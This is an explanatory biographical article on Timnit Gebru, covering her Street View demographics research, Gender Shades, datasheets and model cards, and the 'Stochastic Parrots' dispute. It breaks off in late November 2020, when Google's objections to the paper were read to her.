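# Timnit Gebru: career, research and public views

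## How did Gebru come to computer vision, and what did her doctoral research show?

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist known for her research on bias in artificial intelligence (AI) and her public criticism of the companies that build it. She trained as an electrical engineer, designed audio hardware at Apple and earned a doctorate at Stanford University in computer vision, the field that develops software to interpret images. Other researchers came to know her through a 2018 study of how poorly commercial face-analysis software performs on darker-skinned women. Most people outside the field first heard of her in December 2020, when her job at Google ended in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. A year later she founded the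 Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit. In September 2026 she won a Right Livelihood Award for, in the words of Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026), "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence".

### From Addis Ababa to Stanford

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, in an Eritrean family. Her mother was an economist, and her father, who died when she was small, had a PhD in electrical engineering. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a profile for Wired, reports that she left Ethiopia after war broke out with Eritrea in 1998, when she was 15 and Ethiopia was deporting some of her relatives. The United States refused her a visa, so she joined a sister in Ireland, and a year later the US admitted her as a refugee. She finished school near Boston and entered Stanford in September 2001, where she chose electrical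 engineering, her father's field.

An experimental piano key that she built for a course helped her win an internship at Apple. Short biographies skip over the years that followed, and the only itemised dates come from Lessie AI's *Timnit Gebru*, a CV on an aggregator's website that may be unreliable. It lists her as an Apple intern in the summer of 2004, a full-time employee from July 2005 to September 2007, and a part-time one until August 2011. It dates her bachelor's degree to 2008, her master's to 2010 and her doctorate to 2017. Seven years is a long time for a first degree, but the dates fit Simonite's account, in which she held a full-time job while studying and dropped a class in 2008 to canvass for Barack Obama.

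At Apple, she worked on audio circuits for Mac computers and investigated delta-sigma modulators for the iPhone. These modulators turn sound into digital data by sampling it very fast and very coarsely, then pushing the resulting error up to frequencies too high to hear. Her Stanford web page, *Timnit Gebru*, also lists signal processing for the first iPad and "an obligatory year as an entrepreneur".

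The start of Gebru's PhD is the only point on which the accounts don't quite agree. Simonite writes that she had begun it by 2011 and was drifting among classes, while her CV lists a start-up in 2011–12 and the doctorate only from March 2013. She probably enrolled around 2011, and the CV probably counts from the month she joined a laboratory. Her department still appears to have been electrical engineering, since Stanford University's fellowship list, *Previous DARE Fellows*, places her there in 2014. But her interest had moved to software. One of her favourite classes involved writing code to detect human figures in photographs. She told Simonite that she didn't think about surveillance: "I just found it technically interesting."

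### How software learns to see

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each dot. For decades, computer vision researchers decided by hand which patterns in those numbers their programs should look for, such as edges or corners. In deep learning, the program learns many of these patterns from examples, called training data. The program is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculations with millions of adjustable weights. Engineers give it pictures along with the right answers, and after each guess a training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The network can only learn distinctions that are present in its training data.

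In 2013 Gebru joined the laboratory of Fei-Fei Li, who had done as much as anyone to supply such examples. Li's ImageNet project paid contractors small sums to label what pictures from the web showed (cat, coffee cup, cello), and collected some 15 million images. Simonite recounts that with that much training data and powerful chips, deep learning produced far more accurate vision software than earlier methods had.

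Li next wanted networks to make finer distinctions. Two of her students had scraped 50 million images from Google Street View, Google's collection of street-level photographs, and planned to train a network to identify the make and model of every car in them. They then began to wonder whether the cars on a street could reveal something about the people who lived there, and Gebru spent the next few years studying that question.

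### The Street View project

*Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup* (Gebru, Krause and colleagues, 2017) presents the main results, on demographics and voting. A slightly earlier companion paper by nearly the same group, *Fine-Grained Car Detection for Visual Census Estimation* (Gebru, Krause and colleagues, 2017), used the same car data to study other questions, including crime and pollution.

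Gebru's doctoral research used cars because more than 90% of American households own one, and what they own depends on their income, needs and taste. Cars are also hard to tell apart. A 2007 Honda Accord, for example, differs from a 2008 one in its tail lights. Computer scientists call the task of telling apart similar members of one category fine-grained classification, whereas ordinary recognition only has to separate a car from a cat.

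The team first took a list of 15,213 car types from the website Edmunds.com. It then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether pairs of types looked different. Two pairs in every batch of six had known answers, and the team threw out the responses of anyone who got those wrong. After merging the lookalikes and dropping types with too few pictures, it had 2,657 visually distinct categories, which covered nearly every car sold in the US since 1990.

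The team then needed labelled pictures. Sellers on cars.com and Craigslist have good reason to state exactly what they are selling, so the team got 313,099 labelled photographs almost for free from their listings and some on Edmunds. Street View pictures have no such descriptions, so the team advertised for car experts, gave each applicant an hour's trial, and kept only those who could label a car a minute with at least 80% precision. The 110 who passed spent about 2,000 hours producing 69,562 labels.

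The 50 million unlabelled images covered 200 cities: the two largest in each state and the next hundred largest in the country. The team sampled points 25 metres apart along the roads and used images from six camera angles at each point, mostly dating from 2013.

The team detected the cars in a separate step from identifying them, using a deformable part model, an older technique that looks for the parts of an object in roughly the right arrangement. They chose a version that processed all the images in two weeks, because the most accurate version would have taken two months for a modest gain in accuracy. It found 22 million cars, about a third of all the vehicles in those cities and 8% of those in the country.

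A convolutional neural network, then the standard type of deep learning model for images, assigned each car to a category. Its training data included many sharp sales photographs but few blurry street scenes, so the team repeated every street example ten times and shrank the sales photographs to the resolution of the street images. They also misaligned the frames around the cars to imitate the detector's mistakes.

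The network named the exact category 33% of the time, while a random guess would be right about once in 2,657 tries. It identified the make correctly 66% of the time, the model 52%, and whether the car was American or foreign 88%. Many of its errors are also harmless here. Gebru and colleagues point out in the companion paper that confusing two trims of the 2001 Accord doesn't affect conclusions about a neighbourhood, though mistaking a new BMW for an old Honda would.

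The counting method softens the errors further, because the system never has to settle on one answer. The expected number of cars of type *c* in an image is a sum over all the frames the detector drew:

expected count of *c* = Σ P(frame holds a car) × P(car is type *c*, if it is a car)

If a frame is 80% likely to hold a car, and that car is 50% likely to be a particular Accord, the frame adds 0.4 to the total for that Accord. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of images, but the network also had a systematic bias towards popular makes when it was wrong, which does not cancel out.

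### From cars to people

For the demographics paper, the team described each city, zip code or voting precinct with 88 numbers, including the average price and fuel economy of its cars, the share of each body type and the share of each of 58 makes. It then fitted fairly simple statistical models to match these numbers to known figures from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's continuous household survey, and from the 2008 presidential election. For income and voting it used ridge regression, which finds the best weighted sum of the numbers while penalising large weights, so that chance patterns in the data have less effect. For race and education it used logistic regression, which makes the estimated shares in each place add up to 100%.

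To test the result fairly, the team split the places by the first letter of their county. Counties from A to C, with 35 cities, served for training, and counties from D to Z, with the other 165, for testing. No survey or voting data from the test places went into the estimates for them. Gebru and colleagues then compared estimates with official figures, city by city:

| Quantity estimated | Correlation (r) across the 165 test cities |
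|---|---|
| Median household income | 0.82 |
| Share of Asian residents | 0.87 |
| Share of Black residents | 0.81 |
| Share of White residents | 0.77 |
| Share with a graduate degree | 0.70 |
| Share with a bachelor's degree | 0.58 |
| Share with some college | 0.62 |
| Share with a high school degree only | 0.65 |
| Share without a high school degree | 0.54 |
| Vote for Obama, 2008 | 0.73 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates and true values fall on a straight line, and 0 that they have no linear relation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation between cities that the estimates account for, which was about two thirds for income and under a third for people without a high school degree. So the method was good at estimating income and race but mediocre for some levels of schooling. It was also weaker for smaller areas, with the correlation for voting falling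 to 0.57 across single precincts, which average about a thousand people.

Some of the precinct results look better than they are. In Gilbert, Arizona, the model classified 58 of 60 precincts correctly, or 97%, but only two precincts there voted Democratic, so guessing "Republican" every time would also have scored 58. Milwaukee is better evidence, because the model got 264 of 311 precincts right and picked out a few Republican precincts on the edges of a very Democratic city.

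Hondas and Toyotas were associated with Asian neighbourhoods, Buicks and Oldsmobiles with Black ones, and pickup trucks and Volkswagens with White ones. Sedans were associated with Democratic precincts and extended-cab pickups with Republican ones. According to the paper, a city had an 88% chance of voting Democratic if sedans outnumbered pickups during a 15-minute drive through it, and an 82% chance of voting Republican if pickups outnumbered sedans.

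The arithmetic behind this is plain counting. Take the test cities with more sedans than pickups and ask what fraction of them Obama won:

P(Democratic, given more sedans) = cities with more sedans that Obama won ÷ all cities with more sedans = 88%

The 82% is the share of cities with more pickups than sedans that voted for Obama's opponent. (The February 2017 preprint names that opponent as Mitt Romney in its formulas, evidently by mistake, since its data are the 2008 votes for Obama and John McCain.) The 15-minute drive is an illustration, and the calculation used the full vehicle count for each city. The test matched photographs from 2013 and 2014 to the 2008 vote, so it did not forecast an election, although the abstract refers to how a city will vote in the "next" one. The preprint also does not report how many cities voted for each candidate. Big cities tend to vote Democratic, and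 an 88% hit rate is less impressive if, say, 75% of the cities voted for Obama.

### What the cars cannot show

All of these are correlations between places, so they establish nothing certain about any individual. A precinct with many pickups may vote Republican even if the pickup owners don't. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individual traits from group averages the ecological fallacy. The mistake would be serious if someone used the method to guess a particular driver's race or politics.

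Car data also becomes outdated. General Motors stopped making Oldsmobiles in 2004, so a brand associated with Black neighbourhoods in 2013 has since been disappearing from the roads, and American buyers have moved from sedans to SUVs. Using the method today would require a new catalogue of cars and fresh survey data to refit the weights. This makes it harder to track the population in close to real time, as Gebru and her colleagues hoped to do, though they proposed the method as a complement to surveys, not a replacement. In *Measuring social, environmental and health inequalities using deep learning and street imagery*, Suel, Polak and colleagues (2019) used a network to predict income, education and crime directly from street images, without classifying cars first. Their approach needs no car catalogue, but researchers can no longer see how a particular car, such as a Buick, affects an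 estimate.

The alphabetical split sensibly keeps training and test data apart, but every city in both sets is among the largest in its state or in the country. The results show that a model fitted to some large American cities works in others, not how well it would work in small towns and farming counties, where pickups may indicate something different.

### The companion paper and the thesis

The companion paper contains the best evidence that the car counts themselves were sound. Gebru and colleagues checked them against vehicle registrations in three Massachusetts cities, and the correlation across zip codes was above 0.5 for 25 of the 30 most common makes. The correlation with the national mix of makes was 0.97.

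The paper's findings from those counts are more uneven in quality. It measured segregation by whether cars of similar price clustered together, and found large clusters of expensive and cheap cars in Chicago but almost none in Jacksonville, Florida. For pollution, it compared the average fuel economy of the detected cars in each state with published carbon footprints, and found that states with more fuel-efficient cars tended to have lower emissions (r = −0.66). Burlington, Vermont, ranked greenest, and Casper, Wyoming, had the lowest fuel economy. As support, the paper noted that Burlington runs on renewable power and that Wyoming mines the most coal, but neither fact concerns cars. It also reported that areas with many vans tended to have high crime, a result that depends on crime data Gebru later came to doubt.

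Her 2017 thesis, "Visual computational sociology: computer vision methods and challenges", combined this work with research on the technical problems it had raised. Visual computational sociology means using large collections of public images to learn about society, as Klein explained in *Image-recognition Study Led Researcher to Examine Social Implications, Biases* after Gebru gave a seminar on it at MIT. Two further papers from 2017 dealt with challenges that any such project would meet. One was on labelling fine-grained categories without experts, and the other was on domain adaptation, which means getting a model trained on one kind of picture to work on another. The thesis work won a competition at that year's LDV Vision Summit, according to MIT Technology Review's *Timnit Gebru*. She later applied computer vision to social questions again at DAIR, using aerial images. Gebru and colleagues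 gave privacy one sentence near the end of the demographics paper, calling it "a central concern moving forward".

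## Why did she turn from building AI systems to studying their harms?

Gebru's doctoral work could have led to a well-paid industry job. In January 2017, she presented the Street View results at a Stanford event on AI and finance, where, Simonite reports, her talk drew more interest than any other. One investor marvelled at how much data Google must have. That summer, she instead joined a Microsoft group that studied fairness. By then, she had been growing uneasy for about two years, first about who worked in AI and then about the data in her own thesis.

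### Six people out of 8,500

In 2015 Gebru went to Montreal for her first Neural Information Processing Systems conference (then called NIPS, now NeurIPS), the field's top meeting. She noticed immediately how white and male it was. At the next year's conference she counted six other Black people among an estimated 8,500 attendees. "I was literally panicking," she recalls in MIT Technology Review's *We're in a diversity crisis* (2018). She counted only people she met, but even if she missed nine out of ten, less than 1% of attendees were Black.

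Afterwards she wrote on Facebook that she was worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community", not about machines taking over the world. Part of her reasoning was that researchers choose which problems to work on and tend to overlook those that never affect them or anyone they know.

Gebru already had a small mailing list for Black researchers. In 2017 she and Rediet Abebe, then a graduate student at Cornell, founded Black in AI, which held its first workshop at that December's NIPS in Long Beach, California. Gebru invited Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a young programmer who was starting to think that AI was not for her. Raji's team at a start-up had built a filter for nude and violent photos, then found that it flagged people of colour more often because they appeared more often in the pornography it was trained on. Raji stayed in the field and later co-wrote several of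 the papers described below.

The group also took up visa problems. In *Role Models in AI*, an interview for the education nonprofit AI4ALL, Gebru told Halmi that half of the Ethiopians who apply for a US or British visa don't get one, and that she expected visa trouble at the 2018 conference in Montreal. Canada then refused visas to dozens of African researchers. The early evidence that Black in AI was helping is anecdotal. Abebe told Gebru that many Black students had won places on Cornell's PhD programmes after the group encouraged people to apply.

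### COMPAS and the crime data

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that courts across the US use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It found that COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people. The company that made the program disputed this, claiming "accuracy equity and predictive parity" in the title of its reply. Predictive parity means that, among people the program labels high-risk, the same share of each group go on to reoffend.

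Both sides can be right. In a made-up example, 500 of 1,000 people in group A reoffend, compared with 200 of 1,000 in group B. A program flags 70% of the reoffenders in each group, and 70% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 350 | 140 |
| Flagged wrongly | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
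| Share of those flagged wrongly | 30% | 7.5% |

The flags are equally reliable for both groups, yet someone in group A who will never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program cannot equalise the reliability of its flags and both kinds of error, so somebody has to decide which matters most.

Recorded crime rates may be wrong, which troubled Gebru about her own research linking vans to high-crime areas. She told IEEE Pulse, a biomedical engineering magazine, that such data show arrests and reported crimes, not who committed a crime. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they record more offences there, and a model trained on those records will rate the neighbourhood as more dangerous. Police who use that model to plan patrols will then make even more arrests there.

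Simonite writes that the ProPublica article prompted this doubt. Gebru says it arose when her team discussed where to get crime figures, and that she then learned from the article how widely institutions were already using such algorithms. Either way, she expressed it in the final chapter of her thesis, where she wrote that most data-mining work suffers from algorithmic bias, "including my own works described in this thesis", and that she planned to spend her career identifying and reducing it. This is better evidence of her motives than the later interviews because she wrote it at the time.

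She had hesitated before making the change. Her adviser, Fei-Fei Li, had encouraged her to connect her technical work with her interest in social justice, but Gebru feared that people would then see her as a Black woman first and a technologist second.

### Gender Shades

Gebru then took a postdoctoral post in the Fairness, Accountability, Transparency and Ethics (FATE) group at Microsoft Research in New York. She spent much of her time there on public education, and she opposed a Department of Homeland Security proposal for software to monitor immigrants' social media. Her best-known work from this period was with Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab who had found that some face-detection software couldn't detect her face unless she put on a white mask.

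In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested software that labels a photographed face as male or female. They first looked at two existing sets of test photos and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. Darker-skinned women made up just 4.4% of the first set, a US government benchmark, so a product could fail on nearly all of them and still score well.

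They therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The researchers used skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between countries and cover many shades, though they acknowledged that the scale is coarse for darker skin.

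In April and May 2017 they ran the photos through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese computer vision company. These are the error rates:

| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

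(The paper defines the error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", but its figures only fit together if they give the share of each group's faces that the product got wrong.)

Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the faces but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors. The overall figures conceal this because an average gives a small group little weight. In an invented example, if 80% of faces have a 1% error rate and the other 20% have a 35% error rate, the overall rate is:

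0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 35% = 0.8% + 7.0% = 7.8%

A vendor could advertise that product as 92% accurate, although it fails for more than a third of the smaller group.

Photo quality is unlikely to explain the result, even though the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at the South African portraits, which were consistent and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. All of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women. This doesn't prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. They suggest that the training data may also have lacked some facial shapes, or some of the ways women in different places present themselves.

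Buolamwini started the project before Gebru joined. According to Simonite, Buolamwini had already noticed the problem when they met, and Gebru began by advising her on publishing her results. Gebru is the second of the paper's two authors, and both helped label the parliamentarians' faces. The paper doesn't otherwise describe how they divided the work, but Gebru told Halmi that Buolamwini's range of skills had been necessary to complete the project.

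Many profiles also misdescribe what the study tested. Fortune (2022) calls it a study of bias in "facial recognition software", and the introduction to Halmi's interview in effect does the same. Facial recognition means identifying someone, either by checking whether two photos match or by searching a database for a face. None of the three products had to do that in this test.

### What the vendors changed

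IBM and Microsoft responded with contrite statements, and all three companies released new versions within about seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. Overall error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and error on darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 points. The error gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. IBM had reported just 3.5% error on darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, because it counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

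Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first study had not named. On darker-skinned women, Amazon's product had an error rate of 31.4% and Kairos's 22.5%. This suggests that naming companies pushed them to act, although nobody knows how Amazon or Kairos would have scored in 2017. The re-test wasn't fully independent, because Buolamwini worked on both studies. The vendors could also have rebuilt the photo set from the paper's description and tuned their products to it.

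None of these tests measures face identification, which is what police use. A product may be bad at guessing gender but good at matching faces, or the reverse, so Gender Shades alone could not show that the problem extended to face recognition. Evidence of that came in 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a test of 189 algorithms. It found that false matches between two photos were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

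As one of the fixes, IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces, but it took the photos from the image-sharing site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to have their pictures used for facial recognition.

### Datasheets and model cards

Gebru's main project at Microsoft was about how researchers choose and document their data. At Apple she had worked with components that came with a datasheet listing their test results and recommended uses. Machine learning researchers had nothing similar for datasets and often took whatever data was easiest to get. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that whoever makes a dataset should answer a standard set of questions about it. They would explain why they collected the data, who paid for it, what it contains and which groups of people it includes. They would also say how they got the data, whether those people consented,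 what nobody should use it for and who will maintain it.

"Datasheets for Datasets" recommends that dataset creators read its questions before collecting data, while they can still change the plan. It also advises against having software fill in the answers, because the questions are partly meant to make people think.

"Datasheets for Datasets" includes an example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 news photos that researchers had long used to test face recognition. The datasheet records that 77.5% of the people in the set are male and 83.5% White, that fewer than 2% are aged 20 or under, and that nobody asked for their consent. Anyone planning to use the set to test face recognition for schools would learn from one page that it is unsuitable.

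In trials at two large technology companies, product teams tended to skip questions about law and ethics when they were in a separate section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them through the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

A datasheet describes the data that goes into a model, while a model card describes how well the finished model works and for whom. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages that gives a model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, and its error rates by group. Margaret Mitchell led the work at Google, and Gebru, who had just arrived there, is the last of the paper's nine authors. The card also gives results for combinations of groups because, as Gender Shades had shown, results for each group alone can hide higher error rates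 where groups overlap. The paper cites a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The court saw that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for its factories, but missed that the women were all White and the Black workers were all men.

Their sample card covers a model that detects smiles. When the model labels someone as smiling, it is wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card recommends the model for uses such as finding cheerful photos and warns against using it to judge emotions, since people can smile without being happy.

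Datasheets and model cards have both spread widely. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each of the papers that introduced them, and notes that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, has adopted model cards. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) treats datasheets as the existing standard and proposes only a few extra questions on security. However, *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the documentation for public datasets usually describes their uses but often gives no account of how people collected or processed the data, which is where a reader would look for information about consent and bias.

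Neither document can force anyone to be honest or to act on what it reveals. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains, and Mitchell and colleagues that a model card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". A model card also need not describe the training data in full. If the data are proprietary, for example, its creators are asked only for basic details, such as how much of the data comes from each group. Gebru wanted more than voluntary documentation, and told IEEE Pulse that algorithms needed a regulator to test them before use, as foods and drugs have.

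### The Ethical AI team

Mitchell had started a small Ethical AI team at Google in late 2017 and wanted Gebru to join it. Women who had worked in Google's AI lab warned Gebru that it was hostile to women and people of colour. She had also recently signed a letter urging the company to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. She accepted after Mitchell offered to lead the team jointly with her, and joined in September 2018.

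The team grew to about a dozen people, including sociologists, anthropologists and computer scientists. It mainly did research, but it also tried to change products, often by persuasion. When the team noticed that Gmail's suggested replies defaulted to "he" if a message mentioned an engineer, one member spoke privately to an engineer on the project, and Google eventually removed gendered pronouns from the feature. Google's cloud division adopted model cards. The team also helped persuade the company to limit its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Amazon and Microsoft sold much broader services. That decision is the best evidence of the team's influence, because it probably cost Google some revenue.

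Gebru also kept working on data. She and a researcher named Jo looked at what machine learning practitioners could learn from archivists about building collections. This included questions of consent, power and privacy, which the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes as "a step beyond datasheets".

The team's most ambitious proposal was a procedure for companies to audit their own AI. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a paper with Gebru and Mitchell among its nine authors, point out that outsiders can usually test a product only after its release, and can see only its outputs. Employees can inspect the training data and earlier versions, and can intervene before launch. The framework has five stages:

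1. **Scoping:** the auditors ask what the product is for and whom it might harm.
2. **Mapping:** they find out who is building it, interview them, and list the ways it could fail.
3. **Artifact collection:** they gather the documents, including a datasheet and a model card, and may require the product team to write any that are missing.
4. **Testing:** they test the product, starting with the risks they ranked highest.
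5. **Reflection:** they weigh the results and decide what to recommend, which may be to abandon the product.

The paper applies this to two imaginary projects. One is a tool that screens families for child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The other is a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The mapping stage shows that the booth would work badly for some autistic people and for people from cultures where smiling in photos is unusual.

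Raji and colleagues concede that outside auditors face less pressure from within the company. An internal auditor has better access but works for the people whose product is under review. The framework gives that auditor no power to publish a finding or stop a launch if managers disagree.

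## How did her employment at Google end?

Gebru's job at Google ended on 2 December 2020, about two weeks after a vice president told her to retract a paper on large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. She had helped lead the Ethical AI team for just over two years.

### Large language models in 2020

Google's language model BERT predicts a missing word from the words on either side. GPT-3, from OpenAI, predicts the next word from those before it and can write whole articles one word at a time. Older models looked back over only about five words. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, a type of neural network that can take in much longer passages. It kept improving as engineers enlarged it and gave it more text. BERT had 340 million adjustable weights and learned from 16 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3, launched in June 2020, had 175 billion weights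 and learned from 570 gigabytes.

Models of this size could also answer questions and summarise documents, tasks that had previously each required separate software. Google was using BERT in its search engine by October 2019. Kahn (2020) writes in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this* that Google had a second commercial interest in BERT, because it runs best on processors that only Google's cloud customers can rent.

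### A paper with seven authors

In September 2020, Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of language models, and that nobody had invited their team. That month Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything about the ethics of these models. Bender hadn't, so they decided to write something together.

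The result was Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a review of existing research with no new experiments. Sources differ on how many people wrote it. The published version lists four authors, one under the joke name "Shmargaret Shmitchell", but its acknowledgments mention seven and add that an employer made some remove their names. Kahn's description implies six, and seems to leave out Bender's graduate student. Seven is correct, because Bender (2022) names them all in her slides for *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*: herself, her student Angelina McMillan-Major, and five Google researchers (Gebru, Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson).

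### What the models cost

The paper's discussion of energy use relies mainly on a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and two colleagues. They estimated that producing one translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. Nearly all of the model's emissions came from neural architecture search, in which software tries out thousands of network designs to find a good one. Bender and colleagues also write that training BERT once takes about as much energy as a flight across America. Kahn puts the emissions at 1,438 pounds, or about 650 kilograms, which is roughly one passenger's share of a one-way flight, not the whole plane's.

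In the same study, raising a translation system's score by 0.1 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that compares machine translations with human ones, cost about $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues argue that such prices shut out most researchers, and that the people harmed by the environmental effects are rarely those who benefit. They ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody is building similar ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

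Google researchers replied in April 2021. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated the 284 tonnes. They had inside knowledge, since their group included everyone who had run the original search, and also Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division. Strubell's estimate multiplied four numbers:

emissions = chips × training steps × hours per step × emissions per chip-hour

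- Strubell's estimate: 8 × 979 million × 0.00028 × 0.2855 lb ≈ 626,000 lb, or 284 tonnes
- Corrected: 1 × 979 million × 0.00012 × 0.2855 lb ≈ 33,500 lb, or 15.2 tonnes

The search tested designs on a smaller stand-in model with smaller batches of text, so each step needed one chip instead of eight and took less than half the time. Strubell's group had assumed that it tested every design at full size, which made their estimate 18.7 times too high. Google also ran the search on faster chips in a more efficient data centre, which brings the figure down to 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the estimated 284 tonnes. This further difference was not a mistake, because Strubell's group had deliberately modelled an average American data centre.

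The search was also a one-off. Google reused the resulting design in a later chatbot, and Patterson and colleagues calculate that this avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search had emitted. Treating the search's emissions as a normal part of training a model is therefore misleading, and "Stochastic Parrots" comes close to doing so.

The wider argument about energy still holds, but in a weaker form. Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the disputed figure and about three times what a full passenger jet emits on a round trip between San Francisco and New York. Training Google's own four large models emitted between 4 and 96 tonnes each. Together they used less than 0.005% of the energy that Google consumes in a year, so they contributed very little to flooding in the Maldives. The $150,000 also looks sound, since it comes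 to about $4.60 for each of the 32,633 chip-hours that Google reports for the search, which is a plausible rental price. Patterson and colleagues agree that the expense of training prevents many people from doing this kind of research, and they credit Bender and Gebru with raising "several legitimate issues".

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by much the same group, reports that outside estimates of emissions had been wrong by factors of 100 to 100,000. To prevent such errors, it recommends that researchers publish their own figures, which Bender and colleagues had also asked for.

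### What the models learn from

Bender and colleagues argue that even a large sample of the web does not represent everyone, because each step in collecting it favours people who already dominate public discussion. Only 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors, for example, are women or girls. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, learned from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. These figures describe who selected the pages, since Reddit users mostly didn't write them. Their choices also influenced the next model, because OpenAI filtered GPT-3's training data to favour pages resembling GPT-2's.

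Filters meant to remove harmful text can make matters worse. The makers of another large dataset excluded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most related to sex. This removed pornography, but also many pages that gay and transgender people wrote about their own lives.

The models then reproduce patterns in their training text. Earlier studies had found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and that GPT-3 could produce abusive text from a harmless prompt. Testing for such bias is difficult, partly because the software that scores text for abuse tends to rate sentences as more abusive when they merely mention a minority group. A model also keeps repeating the attitudes of the year its makers collected the text, unless they can afford to retrain it.

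Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for a dataset that nobody documented when it was made and that has since grown too large to document. They propose that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they can document, which extends Gebru's earlier work on datasheets. This is probably the paper's most radical proposal, since it would have ruled out GPT-3 if applied strictly.

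### The parrot

The title refers to an argument about meaning. Readers automatically imagine a writer with beliefs and intentions, even when a machine produced the text. But a language model has learned only which words tend to appear together. Bender and colleagues conclude that it combines words according to probability "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) As evidence, they cite studies in which models did well on tests of understanding by exploiting accidental clues in the questions. Those studies tested models of BERT's generation, and the abilities of later models have made this conclusion the most disputed claim in the paper.

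Most of the harms it describes don't depend on that claim. Extremists could use a fluent model to fill a message board with fake supporters, whether or not the model understands anything. Mistakes in fluent text are also harder to notice. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

### From the order to the termination

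Gebru had told Dean about the paper in October 2020, and he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She also told Google's communications department. Simonite quotes an academic who found the submitted draft "middle of the road", and Mitchell expected people to find it boring.

Around 20 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of Google Research, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. According to Gebru, Kacholia said that product leaders and others had judged the paper unacceptable. Gebru had to withdraw it, or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues, by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

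On Thanksgiving Day, 26 November, Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a document listing the objections. Kacholia had given it to him with instructions to read it to her but not to send it. The account of its contents comes from Gebru's memory and notes she took at the time. She recalls complaints that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak, and a claim that Google had designed its own language models to avoid the problems described. She recalls no specific edits.

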